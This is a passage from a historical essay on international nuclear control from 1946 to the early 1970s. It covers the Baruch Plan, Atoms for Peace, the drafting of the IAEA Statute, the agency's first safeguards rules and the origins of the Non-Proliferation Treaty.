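The Soviet bomb programme was probably the strongest cause of the plans' failure. Historians believe that Stalin was fully committed to it after August 1945, and he also firmly opposed foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. If that is right, no American concession on the veto or the survey would have changed the outcome. But Gromyko also said that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons, so even on his account the Soviet decision was partly a response to the American one. The evidence is also thin, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians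 have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American.

Oppenheimer, whom Summerscales quotes, wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer" to why the plans failed, but he also criticised his own government for relying on UN meetings instead of approaching the Soviet leaders directly. Baruch's changes to the American terms explain only part of the failure. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and rejected the Baruch Plan at once, but Gromyko called international ownership itself "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and the report had proposed it before Baruch was involved. The report also left the American bombs until late in the process, so both problems would have remained even without the fight over the veto.

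The majority's concessions in 1947 did not change the Soviet Union's position, but none of them dealt with the order of disarmament. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about what a better offer on that point might have achieved.

American officials also acted with less urgency than they should have. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and Conant had estimated three or four years, and the Soviets took four. Their estimate was a reason to trade away the American monopoly while it still had value, but officials who believed Groves could treat it as something to keep.

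Mutual distrust grew with the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in early 1946 and with quarrels over Eastern Europe and Iran. Even goodwill might not have solved the problem of inspection, because inspectors with enough access to reassure the United States would also have identified targets for an American attack on the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have saved the talks. They suggest that a much larger change might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945, military parity between the two countries, or leaders far more afraid of an arms race.

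This argument is persuasive for the plans that were proposed, all of which tied control to nuclear disarmament. It is weaker for a modest inspectorate without disarmament, because neither side proposed one. Inspectors who visited only a few civilian plants would have posed much less danger of exposing military targets.

### Did anyone want a weaker agency first?

Bush came closest to proposing a weak body that would grow. His UN agency would have begun by exchanging science and acquired inspectors later, but he specified in advance that the process would end with the surrender of American atomic weapons. By March 1946 the plan no longer included this modest beginning. The Authority's first task would have been to take control of the world's uranium and thorium, a power the IAEA has never had.

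The 1946 proposals therefore look like planning if the test is whether anyone described the later stages beforehand, but the plan was for a strong authority that would arrive in steps. The 1947 procedures for finding secret plants described in detail a power that the IAEA lacked for decades. That doesn't make them part of a plan for the IAEA, since governments set them aside and no treaty reserved the power for later use. Eisenhower started from a different offer when he proposed an agency in 1953.

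The timing only partly supports the shock account. Bush and Conant had privately suggested international inspections in September 1944, almost a year before Hiroshima. The bombing then led to a UN commission within six months. There were no safeguards yet to fail, but the bombing frightened governments as much as any event in this history, and they still did not agree on a plan.

The bargaining account fits best, because we can identify what each side would have had to give up. The Soviet Union would have given up its secrecy early, while the United States would have kept its monopoly until a later, unspecified date. In the deal they did reach, at Moscow in 1945, both sides got what they wanted at once. The Americans got agreement that the work would proceed in stages, and the Soviets got a commission accountable to the Security Council.

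Summerscales calls the IAEA a weaker version of the Authority. This is a fair comparison of their powers, but nobody in 1946 meant one to lead to the other. The IAEA leaves nuclear plants in national hands and sends inspectors to check on them, an arrangement that Lilienthal's consultants considered first and rejected.

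## Atoms for Peace and the founding bargain, 1953 to 1957

In the summer of 1946, while the UN commission was still discussing the Baruch Plan, Congress passed the McMahon Act. It barred the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until effective safeguards existed. The United States, Britain and Canada also tried to corner the uranium market. For several years they bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc, according to Fischer's 1997 *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

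By 1953 this policy had failed. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, and both were starting work on nuclear power stations. Norway and the Netherlands, which had taken no part in the wartime bomb project, had run a joint reactor since 1951. American companies feared losing sales to the British and Canadians. Secrecy might still slow other countries down, but it kept the United States out of a new market and gave it no say over what those countries did with their reactors.

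### Eisenhower's bank

In April 1952 Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, appointed a panel under Robert Oppenheimer to advise on the arms race. The panel feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy 100 key industrial targets in American cities. It urged the President to tell the public the facts, and wanted the two powers to limit their arsenals so that neither had to fear a sudden, decisive attack. Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, asked his chief speechwriter to turn this advice into a speech, but the first drafts described little except catastrophe. In September, a month after the Soviet Union tested what Americans took for a hydrogen bomb, Eisenhower thought of something more hopeful to add.

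Eisenhower presented his plan to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in the speech that the Eisenhower Library publishes as *Atoms for Peace* (1953). The main nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, would give some of their uranium and fissile material to an International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would keep a bank of nuclear material, protected against surprise seizure, and share it out for medicine, farming and especially electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". The first contributions would be "small in quantity". Eisenhower saw a great advantage in being able to start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of any attempt at worldwide inspection.

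The bank was also a disarmament scheme. Uranium deposited for use in power reactors would not be available for bombs, so if both sides kept contributing, their stocks might fall too low for either to launch a knockout blow. Starting small was attractive because the agency could weigh what arrived without searching Soviet territory. But weighing deposits would not show how much uranium a country had kept or was still producing. The scheme therefore needed production to stop as well, and Fischer writes in his 1987 essay that it did include an eventual freeze, which the agency would monitor. Monitoring the freeze would require inspectors to enter enrichment and reprocessing plants.

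Eisenhower had discussed the plan only with his closest advisers. He excluded all of the US Atomic Energy Commission except its chairman, Lewis Strauss, as Röhrlich recounts in *Negotiating Verification* (2018). Strauss pointed out that Americans knew little about the Soviet programme and that hydrogen bombs had made stockpile size less important.

The eventual offers to the bank were far too lopsided to bring about disarmament. The United States offered 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and promised to match everyone else's contributions. The Soviet Union offered 50 kg, in low-enriched form, and Britain 20 kg. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700. Fischer calls the bank a "technical fix" that could not make the two governments shrink their arsenals before they had decided to.

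By 1957, the agency looked unlikely to carry out any of Eisenhower's four tasks soon. Distributing nuclear material for electricity would have to wait until power reactors were competitive, although he had told the UN that the technology was "here--now--today". According to Fischer, the speech only implied two of the tasks, applying safeguards (the work for which the IAEA is now best known) and exchanging information. Both became explicit in the first draft of the Statute in 1954.

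### The Soviet turn

The Soviet Union at first rejected the proposal. In January 1954 it objected that peaceful nuclear work could also produce material for bombs, so encouraging it worldwide might intensify the arms race. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, made the same argument to John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, who doubted it. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was better informed. When the Soviets asked how Washington would stop the spread of weapons-grade material, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

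A bank had little point without Soviet deposits. In November 1954 the American delegate told the UN that the agency might do better as a clearing house, which would arrange supplies between countries without holding any material. Britain wrote the first draft of a statute that December, and the Americans soon replied with their own. Eight Western-aligned governments then negotiated on this basis in Washington. Five of them (Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal) were there as uranium producers. The eight planned to found the agency first and invite everyone else afterwards.

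On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks. Stalin's death had made this easier. The United States had also said in May 1954 that it would go ahead with or without Moscow. That probably made staying out less attractive, especially because poorer countries were enthusiastic about the promised help.

That August, scientists from six countries, including both superpowers, met privately in Geneva to discuss how to keep the agency's material out of bombs. The Americans suggested adding radioactive tracers to nuclear fuel so that inspectors could follow it, but the idea, which they had drafted at short notice in a hotel room, proved impracticable. An American task force estimated that a single medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors.

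The Geneva talks did produce one lasting idea, that safeguards should work like a contract. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who led the American delegation, argued that a country asking the agency for a kilogram of enriched uranium should accept supervision as a condition of getting it. Röhrlich interprets this as a way to take the politics out of inspection. Such a contract also meant that inspectors would start with what the agency had supplied, regardless of what else the country had.

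### What India and others objected to

In February 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the original eight countries, and over eight weeks the twelve wrote the Statute in nearly its final form. They met in State Department offices without the press. At the Soviet Union's suggestion, they voted on the text as a whole so that they could show unanimity while still disagreeing on some articles.

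India was the most determined opponent of inspection. Its delegation wanted to put off the subject until the agency was running and could negotiate with each country separately. It also opposed safeguards on natural uranium, arguing that they would favour countries that had their own uranium and would not need the agency's. India had a practical interest too, since it planned to use natural uranium in CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor that later made the plutonium for its 1974 test. France, which resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, supported India on natural uranium. The Soviet Union generally tried to limit the agency's responsibilities and budget.

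India also objected to two of the draft's rules on what happened to material after a country had used it. The first applied safeguards to the plutonium that a reactor made from supplied uranium, then to anything made with that plutonium, and so on. India complained that a country that once accepted help to start its programme would never be free of inspectors. The second let the agency demand custody of any separated plutonium that a country did not need for its current reactors. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha said this would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate the countries they helped.

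The United States, with Britain and Canada, defeated most of these attempts. Natural uranium stayed under safeguards, and so did later generations of material, but India secured a phrase limiting the agency's rights to what was relevant to the particular project or arrangement. At the conference that settled the final text, the French and Swiss found a compromise on plutonium under which the agency could still demand the surplus but had to return it promptly when the country asked for it back for peaceful use under safeguards.

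India had more success with the Board of Governors. The eight-nation draft had proposed 16 seats, with ten reserved for the main uranium producers and the leading contributors of fissile material and technical assistance. Poorer countries would have had to compete for the other six. India proposed the formula that the Board still uses, which gives seats to the most advanced nuclear countries (then five, now ten) and to the leading country in each region that has none of them. Everyone understood that the regional seats would go to India, Brazil, South Africa, Japan and Australia. Two more seats alternated between pairs of uranium producers, one went to a supplier of technical assistance, and the General Conference elected ten members. This produced the 23-member Board that Bhabha complained about, on which India's formula had secured it a seat.

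The Soviet Union obtained a clause that sent questions of international security to the Security Council, where it had the veto that Baruch had tried to remove ten years earlier.

The conference opened in New York in September 1956, under rules that required a two-thirds majority to change the draft. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) reports that 82 countries took part, all supported the final text, and 70 signed it on 26 October. Bernhard Bechhoefer had helped negotiate the text for the United States, and Eric Stein was a law professor.

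### Strong rights and few duties

Article II of the IAEA Statute sets out what people now call the agency's dual mandate. The agency is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. This second duty covers only assistance that the agency gives, requests, supervises or controls, so it did not stop a member from building a bomb with its own uranium, as three of the founders were doing.

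Article III.A.5 lists the situations in which safeguards can apply:

- The agency has supplied the material, equipment or information, or somebody else has supplied it at the agency's request or under its supervision.
- The parties to a deal between two or more countries ask the agency to safeguard it.
- A country asks for safeguards on some or all of its own nuclear work, under the clause that Thailand proposed.

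In the first situation, a country would normally propose an "Agency project", such as a research reactor. The Board would consider whether the project was useful, feasible and safe. If the Board approved it, the country would sign an agreement promising not to use the Agency's help for military purposes and accepting specified safeguards.

Article XII then lets the agency examine the design of a plant, demand records and reports, and approve the method of reprocessing. The agency can also send inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items. It has to consult the government about whom it sends, but the article does not give the government a right to refuse them.

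These rights were extensive, but they applied only under an agreement, which no member had to sign. A country could join, vote and stand for election to the Board without ever admitting an inspector. Members also did not have to buy through the agency or require safeguards on their exports. As Röhrlich notes, the Statute did not deal with secret weapons work, although the UN commission had identified that danger in the 1940s.

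Röhrlich says that the Soviet Union and India brought about this separation between membership and safeguards. Fischer's account of the drafts points to an earlier origin. The eight-nation version, written before either country joined the talks, legally obliged members only to pay their share of the costs. If that is right, the Western founders had given up compulsory inspection before its main opponents entered the negotiations.

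The concession looked less serious in 1955 than it does now. The founders expected uranium to stay scarce and nuclear technology hard to get, so countries would have to come to the agency for them and accept inspection in return. The voluntary system therefore depended on the agency supplying things that countries could not easily get elsewhere.

### How suppliers went around the agency

Before the agency opened, it already faced competition from bilateral agreements. In 1954 Congress rewrote the McMahon Act to allow nuclear cooperation with other countries, and in May 1955 the United States signed the first agreement under the new law, with Turkey. By the end of 1959 it had agreements with 42 countries. The Soviet Union was making similar offers, and by 1968 it had agreements with 26. Senator John Pastore warned that "we shall have lost the battle" if the Soviets were first to bring atomic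 energy to Asia.

Time magazine wrote that an international supplier had originally been attractive because it would free recipients from political commitment and donors from suspicion of their motives. Many members of Congress saw political commitment as an advantage. If the United States supplied countries directly, Congress could decide who received the material and keep it away from the Soviet Union and its allies, and American inspectors could check how recipients used it. Buyers also had little reason to prefer the agency, since dealing with the manufacturer was simpler and cost no more.

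The agency approved many projects, but few involved important plants or large amounts of material. In later years a government might still buy through the agency if it did not want the supplier's name on the contract, as Mexico and Yugoslavia did when they bought power reactors. The equipment went straight from the manufacturer to the customer, and the agency's part was a formality.

In Western Europe, the 1957 Treaty of Rome created Euratom, the nuclear counterpart of the common market, with its own inspectors. Its members preferred to inspect one another, and the United States, though the chief sponsor of the IAEA, encouraged them to write inspection rules into the treaty. The rules used almost the same words as Article XII of the IAEA Statute. Euratom drew up a working system while the IAEA was still struggling to agree on one, so some of the world's most industrialised countries had no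 immediate need for IAEA inspectors.

These arrangements left the agency with little to inspect, but some nuclear trade was still checked. American agreements required inspection, and Euratom's members had accepted it from one another. The Soviet Union required no inspection, but its customers had to promise peaceful use and return their used fuel, along with the plutonium in it. Controls were weakest on sales outside all these systems, and the Statute gave the IAEA no power to prevent them.

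### Did promotion buy control or spread the bomb?

Defenders of the dual mandate often argue that the agency had to promote nuclear energy in order to control it, because poorer countries would accept inspectors only if they also got reactors, training and isotopes. This fits India's position fairly well, since it is hard to see why India would have joined an agency that offered only inspection.

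The description fits the United States less well, because Washington had its own reasons to promote nuclear energy. It wanted export markets, influence in Asia and, after the Suez crisis of 1956, an alternative to oil for Europe. On this view, safeguards made it safe enough to promote nuclear energy. Allan McKnight, the agency's first Inspector General, said that the Baruch Plan had aimed mainly at control, with the spread of nuclear science secondary, and that the IAEA reversed these priorities.

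The agency's own promotional work also gave it little control. It soon decided that its ordinary technical assistance, such as training and visiting experts, did not count as Agency projects and so did not require safeguards. Most of the help that made membership attractive therefore came without inspections. When suppliers traded technology for inspection in the 1950s, they usually did so through the American agreements.

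Critics make the opposite charge, that Atoms for Peace spread the ability to make weapons. The British writer Leonard Beaton remarked in 1966 that only a social psychologist could hope to explain why the nuclear powers had wanted to spread the industry needed to make bombs. American officials knew of the problem before the agency existed. Smith wrote in 1955 that the programme would give a number of countries competence in atomic technology sooner than they would otherwise have gained it, and that the United States had not considered what to do about plutonium from power reactors abroad. That September he recorded Rabi's opinion that even India, which went on to test a nuclear device in 1974, "would go into the weapons business" once it was producing plutonium.

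Information spread even faster than reactors. At the UN conference in Geneva in August 1955, attended by some 1,500 delegates, France published its previously secret reprocessing method, a disclosure that no inspection could undo.

John Hall, who ran international affairs at the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued against giving up the policy. He thought the United States would lose face and that suppliers less worried about diversion would take its place. France soon became such a supplier. After the Suez expedition failed in November 1956, it decided to supply Israel with a reactor at Dimona and reprocessing technology, in a deal that did not involve the IAEA. The Soviet Union fits Hall's argument less well, since it supplied only low-enriched uranium and took its fuel back, while the United States sent South Africa research-reactor fuel enriched to 90%.

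Fischer, who used to work for the IAEA and is not a neutral judge of it, argues that nobody could have stopped the technology from spreading, and that each country's security needs decided whether it built a bomb. The second point is persuasive, because many more countries have the technical ability to make a bomb than have made one. But a government that wants a bomb will build one sooner if it already has a reactor and trained staff. The critics are probably right that Atoms for Peace saved some countries time. It is much harder to show that any country built a bomb only because of the program.

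### The plan of 1953 and what came of it

Eisenhower's 1953 speech set out a plan in stages. Contributions to a bank of nuclear material would start small and grow, the superpowers' stocks would shrink, and production would eventually stop. None of those stages followed, so the speech is poor evidence that the founders foresaw how safeguards would develop. Eisenhower wanted the bank's stock of material to start small, and he presented the absence of worldwide inspection as a virtue.

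The Statute negotiations offer better evidence of foresight. Fischer quotes a remark by Bechhoefer and Stein that the agency's functions would allow it to take responsibility for "universal safeguards if and when the Great Powers agree". So at least one of the Statute's negotiators had a later stage in mind and believed that the text left room for it. But the remark includes no timetable or means of reaching that stage, and it leaves the decision to the great powers. The safeguards that followed in the 1970s were not universal, because the NPT exempted five countries.

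Most of the American bilateral agreements also provided for the IAEA to take over their safeguards eventually. This is the clearest example of planned sequencing from these years, since the same government arranged both the bilateral safeguards and the handover. The arrangement covered only items the United States had supplied.

The slow loss of the American nuclear monopoly mattered most to the agency's founding, because it left Washington with less to protect by secrecy and more to gain from sharing. A sudden shock explains little. The Soviet test of August 1953 made the arms race more frightening, but Acheson had appointed Oppenheimer's panel sixteen months earlier, and there were not yet any safeguards whose failure could have prompted the founding.

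In the founding bargain, the United States got an agency with broad inspection rights on paper, the Soviet Union got a route to the Security Council, and India got a lasting seat on the Board and a limit on what inspectors could ask about. All of them kept the right to refuse inspection of their own programmes. *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a doctoral thesis (Ozga 2001), finds that the decision makers knew such compromises could weaken the system but thought imperfect control was better than none. That was a reason to accept a weak agency in 1957 even if it never became stronger.

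## The first inspections and item-specific rules, 1957 to 1968

The Statute gave inspectors wide rights of access under safeguards, but the IAEA had no general rules for using those rights until 1961 and carried out no inspection until 1962. The commission that planned the agency's first programme in 1957 barely mentioned safeguards. Fischer attributes this to how far apart the West, the Soviet Union and several leading developing countries were in their views, which made it hard to predict how much inspection there would be. Nobody seriously proposed sending inspectors to the three nuclear powers or to Eastern Europe. That left Japan, the developing countries and above all Western Europe, which was planning to use nuclear power on a large scale.

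A 1958 agreement between the United States and Euratom kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. The United States agreed to help Euratom's members build nuclear power stations and to let Euratom, rather than the IAEA, inspect the American material. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first Director General and a former American congressman, sent angry telegrams to Lewis Strauss and President Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American governor on the Board, warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The United States went ahead, mainly because it wanted to strengthen Western Europe and tie West Germany into it.

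By Fischer's account, it also lost the agency Soviet support. Moscow distrusted West Germany more than any other country, and if IAEA inspectors couldn't go there, it had little reason to help them go anywhere else. It sided with India, which proposed in June 1958 that the IAEA should not set up a safeguards division for the time being. The Board rejected this by 17 votes to 6, and in July Cole appointed Roger Smith, a Canadian physicist, as the division's director and first member. Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, says the agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding, so Smith's division seems to have had no inspectors for some time.

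### Japan asks for uranium

Japan wanted three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor called JRR-3, and Canada in effect donated it through the IAEA. Both countries hoped a real case would break the deadlock on the Board. In January 1959 the secretariat submitted a draft agreement and a letter listing some safeguards, such as reactor drawings, periodic reports and inspections, and left the rest for later.

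The Board refused to approve safeguards one part at a time because, as Ozga recounts, it wanted to see the whole package, with clear limits. South Africa questioned whether so little uranium justified any safeguards. France, India and the United Arab Republic (Egypt and Syria) thought natural uranium did not need them, and India suggested that Japan simply promise not to divert the uranium. After several days the Board approved a set of safeguards for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

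Repeating this for every shipment was impractical, so the secretariat drafted general rules that spring. The Board took out the parts on nuclear safety. A committee under Gunnar Randers, the head of Norway's atomic energy institute, then combined the principles and procedures into one text. India and four other Asian countries proposed replacing it with a voluntary system that each country would run for itself. Their proposal failed, and the Board approved the text, INFCIRC/26, on 31 January 1961.

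That June, a separate document set out how inspectors should behave. A government could refuse any individual inspector, was entitled to at least a week's notice of a normal inspection, and could choose the inspector's route and send officials along. Fischer recalls that many governments were shocked at the idea of admitting foreign inspectors, especially when the nuclear powers would not have to.

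The first inspection, in 1962, checked the design of a research reactor in Norway that ran at practically zero power. This was an unthreatening place to start, but even Norway had complained in talks on a project agreement that safeguards would be an unpleasant complication and create extra work. The United States volunteered three research reactors and a power reactor for the agency to practise on.

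### From small reactors to fuel plants

The IAEA's INFCIRC/26, *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961), applied to reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts, the material in them, and small research facilities. As in the Statute, safeguards applied when the IAEA provided supplies or substantial help, or when a country or the parties to a deal asked for them.

The exemptions were generous. Material that the agency supplied was exempt from safeguards if the country's known peaceful stock stayed within 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 200 grams of plutonium or fully enriched uranium. For up to one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent, the country had to send only one routine report a year and received no routine inspections. Reactors below three megawatts were normally exempt, and mines were always exempt. Even the largest reactors under these rules could receive only six routine inspections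 a year.

Under the rules, safeguards covered plutonium that a country made from supplied uranium, but not material that the country later produced with that plutonium.

| Rules | What they added | What still had no procedures |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26, 1961 | Reactors below 100 megawatts | Larger reactors and all fuel plants |
| Addendum, 1964 | Reactors of any size; later generations of material | All fuel plants |
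| INFCIRC/66, 1965 | A clearer and stricter text for all reactors | All fuel plants |
| Revision 1, 1966 | Reprocessing plants | Fuel conversion, fabrication and enrichment |
| Revision 2, 1968 | Conversion and fabrication plants | Enrichment |

The 1964 addendum came about because Canada and the United States were selling power reactors to India, and Britain was selling one to Japan. This may be why India, so hostile to the first rules, did not object. Inspectors gained access "at all times" to the larger reactors. (Röhrlich credits INFCIRC/66 with bringing in large reactors, but the IAEA's own list of versions puts this a year earlier.)

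The Board also wanted a clearer text. Fischer quotes a description of INFCIRC/26 as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history". Randers led another group, which finished a replacement, INFCIRC/66, within a year. The General Conference and the Board both approved it unanimously in 1965.

The new rules tightened safeguards in some ways and loosened them in others. The agency could now inspect a plant at any time if its stock or yearly throughput exceeded 60 "effective kilograms", a unit that weights material by its usefulness for weapons. But the exemption for plutonium and enriched uranium rose from 200 grams to a kilogram. The agency could review a plant's design only to make sure that safeguards would work there, though in 1961 it could also ask whether the plant would serve a military purpose. It also had to avoid hampering a country's economic development. Safeguards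 could lapse when an agreement expired, because the drafters called it only "desirable" to keep safeguarding plutonium produced under the agreement.

Some countries resisted the two revisions. India and Pakistan questioned the need to cover fuel fabrication, and Japan wanted fewer checks on power reactors in return. In August and September 1967 the IAEA tested its methods on a reprocessing plant for the first time, at West Valley in New York State. Ten inspectors took part while the plant processed ten tons of used fuel from the Yankee power station, and less than 0.3% of the nuclear material remained unaccounted for.

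### A safeguarded reactor next to an unsafeguarded one

Under item-specific safeguards like these, a country could accept inspectors at one plant and keep them out of another. For example, a country might buy a power reactor from the United States, and both governments might ask the IAEA to safeguard it. If the country then mined its own uranium and built a second reactor and a reprocessing plant without outside help, it could keep inspectors out of those two plants.

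Under INFCIRC/66, in the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), nuclear material came under safeguards in six ways:

- The IAEA supplied it through a project.
- The parties to a deal between countries submitted it.
- The country volunteered it.
- It passed through a safeguarded plant.
- The country produced it from or with safeguarded material.
- The country substituted it for safeguarded material.

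The uranium in the second reactor meets none of these conditions, and neither does the plutonium the country makes from it. Inspectors can count every fuel rod in the imported reactor, but they have no right to enter the second reactor next door. The country has broken no agreement, because it never promised anything about the second reactor.

Moving safeguarded fuel into the second reactor would bring in inspectors, but safeguards might not cover all the plutonium the reactor made. If safeguarded fuel held less than 30% of the fissionable isotopes in the core, safeguards covered only that share of the new plutonium. At 20%, a reactor that made 10 kg of plutonium in a year would have 2 kg under safeguards and 8 kg outside them, enough for a first bomb by the IAEA's estimate.

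India's position was similar, except that it had imported both sets of reactors. In 1963 it agreed to IAEA safeguards on two American power reactors at Tarapur. CIRUS, the research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in 1956, had no safeguards. Canada had wanted them at least on the fuel it sent, but India replied that its word was enough and hinted that it might turn to the Soviet Union. India also made half of the first fuel load itself. The Tarapur talks gave the United States a chance to ask for safeguards on the heavy water it had supplied to CIRUS, but insisting on them would have put the Tarapur agreement at risk.

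Exporters could also supply uranium without IAEA safeguards. In 1962 and 1963, South Africa and Israel told the agency that South Africa had delivered ten tonnes of uranium oxide to Israel. Israel had promised to use it peacefully, but nobody placed it under safeguards.

### Why the Soviet Union changed sides

In June 1963 the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend safeguards to larger reactors. He surprised the other governors by telling the Board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. The change may have been less sudden than it looked, because nobody on the Board had voted against the same extension in February.

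Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear scientist long involved with the IAEA, attributed the change mainly to the thaw between the superpowers after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The thaw made cooperation easier, and the two governments agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. But the thaw doesn't explain why Moscow wanted stronger safeguards in particular.

The Soviet Union may have learned from its experience with China what nuclear help could lead to. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later claimed that his country had given Chinese bomb designers nearly everything they asked for, and had packed a prototype bomb for shipment before cancelling at the last moment. Fischer warns that Khrushchev was not always reliable. Safeguards could not undo help already given, so the experience with China is a better explanation for a general change in Soviet attitudes than for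 any immediate aim.

Fischer attributes Moscow's support for IAEA safeguards in 1963 mainly to its fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat whom Röhrlich cites, recalled the same fear, as well as worries about China, and joked that on safeguards his country became "more Catholic than the Pope". Ozga adds Japan. But Euratom still kept the IAEA out of West Germany, so Moscow could only hope that the system it supported would one day apply there.

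The West German explanation is still the most convincing of the three, because it explains Moscow's interest in inspection itself. It also fits the offer that Moscow's allies Poland and Czechoslovakia made in 1966 to put all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards if West Germany did the same. The Soviet Union risked little by changing sides, since it offered none of its own reactors for inspection.

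### Suppliers hand over their inspections

Japan had suggested in 1958 that the IAEA take over the safeguards in its agreement with the United States, and Washington had agreed to this once the agency was ready. On 23 September 1963 the three parties signed an agreement covering all the American-supplied plants and fuel in Japan, including two large reactors and 11 smaller reactors and test assemblies. Britain followed with the plants and fuel it had supplied to Japan.

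The United States decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in all its new or amended agreements, except those with Euratom, and Britain did the same. Fischer attributes the timing to the agency's growing competence and its nearly complete set of rules. The decision was still a sacrifice for Washington, which valued the direct control its own agreements gave it.

Competition between suppliers probably made the sacrifice easier. Buyers could play suppliers off against each other, as India had done with Canada, and Cole accused the United States of letting its customers write their own rules. From 1957 a group of Western suppliers had tried to agree on common terms, but Canada would not demand safeguards on its uranium unless the other suppliers did the same. IAEA rules gave suppliers a shared standard, so a supplier that insisted on inspection was less likely to lose the sale.

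Every American partner except Japan objected at first to IAEA inspectors replacing American ones. They knew and liked the American inspectors, whereas an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. Some also thought the agency was incompetent or a cover for spies. But many of their agreements with the United States were due for amendment and they still needed American supplies, so they agreed. The handover was slow, and in 1969 American inspectors still made 52 inspections in five countries.

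By June 1964 the IAEA had safeguards agreements with 11 countries, covering 36 reactors. Six years later it had agreements with 32 countries, covering 78 reactors and four other plants, and its safeguards budget had grown from $354,000 in 1965 to nearly $1.3 million.

### Foresight or an order book?

This period supports the step-by-step view better than any other before 1997. INFCIRC/26 stated that procedures for other kinds of plant would follow "as the probable need for them becomes evident", and it required a general review after two years. INFCIRC/66 made similar provision for plants other than reactors. The rules for reprocessing were even approved before there was much need for them. In 1970, four years after the Board approved them, the agency's agreements covered only two pilot reprocessing plants.

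The Board could also extend the system without a new treaty, because the Statute already allowed countries to ask for safeguards on their deals and the American agreements already provided for a handover. When the Board restored access "at all times" for large reactors, it used a right the Statute had given the agency in 1957.

The timing of most of these steps, however, depended on exports. The Board wrote general rules after Japan asked for uranium, and extended them to large reactors when India and Japan were buying some. The Japanese request was partly a plan by Canada and Japan, not the agency, to force the Board to act. No safeguards failure had been exposed before any of these steps, so there is little to support the shock explanation except the Cuban crisis and its effect on Soviet policy.

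Bargaining explains much of what the rules contained. Customers accepted inspectors because they wanted reactors and fuel, and in return they got exemptions, protection for commercial secrets and limits on what the agency could demand. Bargaining explains the Soviet Union's support in 1963 less easily, because it received nothing definite in return.

The drafters planned for more kinds of plant, but did not require any country to submit all its plants to safeguards. Australia's governor argued that effective safeguards would have to take account of all the nuclear material and facilities in a country. Poland's governor thought that safeguards would become essential once nuclear plants were common everywhere, but that they would then have to cover all nuclear projects and materials. The Board did not require governments to accept either view, and in 1968 a country that could build its own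 reactor could still keep inspectors out of it.

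## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: wider coverage, narrower access, 1968 to 1972

The NPT, which governments negotiated in Geneva rather than Vienna, required all its members without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards, a duty the Board of Governors had not imposed. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The IAEA's members then spent most of a year deciding what inspectors could do under it. In those talks, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries secured tighter limits on routine inspections than those in the older rules.

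### Why the superpowers wanted a treaty

Ireland had formally proposed such a treaty about ten years earlier, according to Fischer. The idea gained ground in the 1960s as relations between the superpowers improved and more countries became nuclear powers, with France testing a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. Item-specific safeguards could not stop another country from building one.

The superpowers gave up little by agreeing to a treaty that froze the number of nuclear powers at five. The treaty also offered the Soviet Union what it had wanted since 1963, a binding West German promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, with inspectors to check it. American and Soviet delegates settled many points between themselves, sometimes on a hike in the mountains near Geneva or a trip on a yacht. Röhrlich reports that both Western industrial and non-aligned countries resented these private talks, which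 the scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have called "superpower collusion".

The IAEA was the obvious body to do the checking because it had inspectors, rules for most kinds of plant, and the support of both superpowers. Röhrlich found that its founders had neither planned a worldwide role for it nor ruled one out. The clause that Thailand had proposed in 1956 allowed it to take on the work without amending its Statute. But it still needed an agreement with each country, and on the day the treaty entered into force the agency's Inspector General, Rudolf Rometsch, warned reporters not to expect it to "swing into action next Monday".

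### What each side promised

Article II contains the central promise. As it stands in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the UN disarmament office's copy of the text, countries without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire them or any other nuclear explosive device. Three more articles set out the rest of the exchange:

- Under Article III, these countries accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Exporters may supply them only if safeguards will apply.
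- Under Article IV, every member keeps the right to use nuclear energy peacefully, and members that can help others to do so undertake to cooperate.
- Under Article VI, every member, including the nuclear powers, undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

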